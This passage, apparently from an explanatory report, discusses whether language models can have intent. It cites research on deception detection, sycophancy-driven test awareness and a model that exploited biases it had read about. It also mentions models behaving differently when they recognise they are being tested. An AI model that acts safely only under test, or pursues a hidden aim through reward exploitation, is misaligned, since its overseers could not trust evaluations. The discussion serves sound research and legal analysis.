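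*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by using a relationship between its internal states and the world, this doesn't show that the model uses the relationship intentionally.

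*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more practical problem, which is that it is hard to tell what a language model believes. We can often infer a dog's beliefs from its actions because we can assume that it wants food, but we don't know which drives, if any, to assume for a language model. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it may also have taken no action outside the conversation that would show which statement to believe.

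The same behaviour in a test can have several explanations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering a model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its test awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. Anthropic notes that a model that recognises a test might simply be reminded of its ethical principles and have no plan to deceive. Marks and colleagues' model is a better candidate for having an intention, because a general aim explains why it exploited biases it had only read about. Someone could still call that aim a learned pattern rather than an intention.

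A developer doesn't need to answer this question to measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and a model that is safe only in tests is dangerous whether or not it intends to be. The 2026 federal credit rule does require intent, so a court applying it would have to decide whether a model could have that intent, or look for it in the people who built and used the model.
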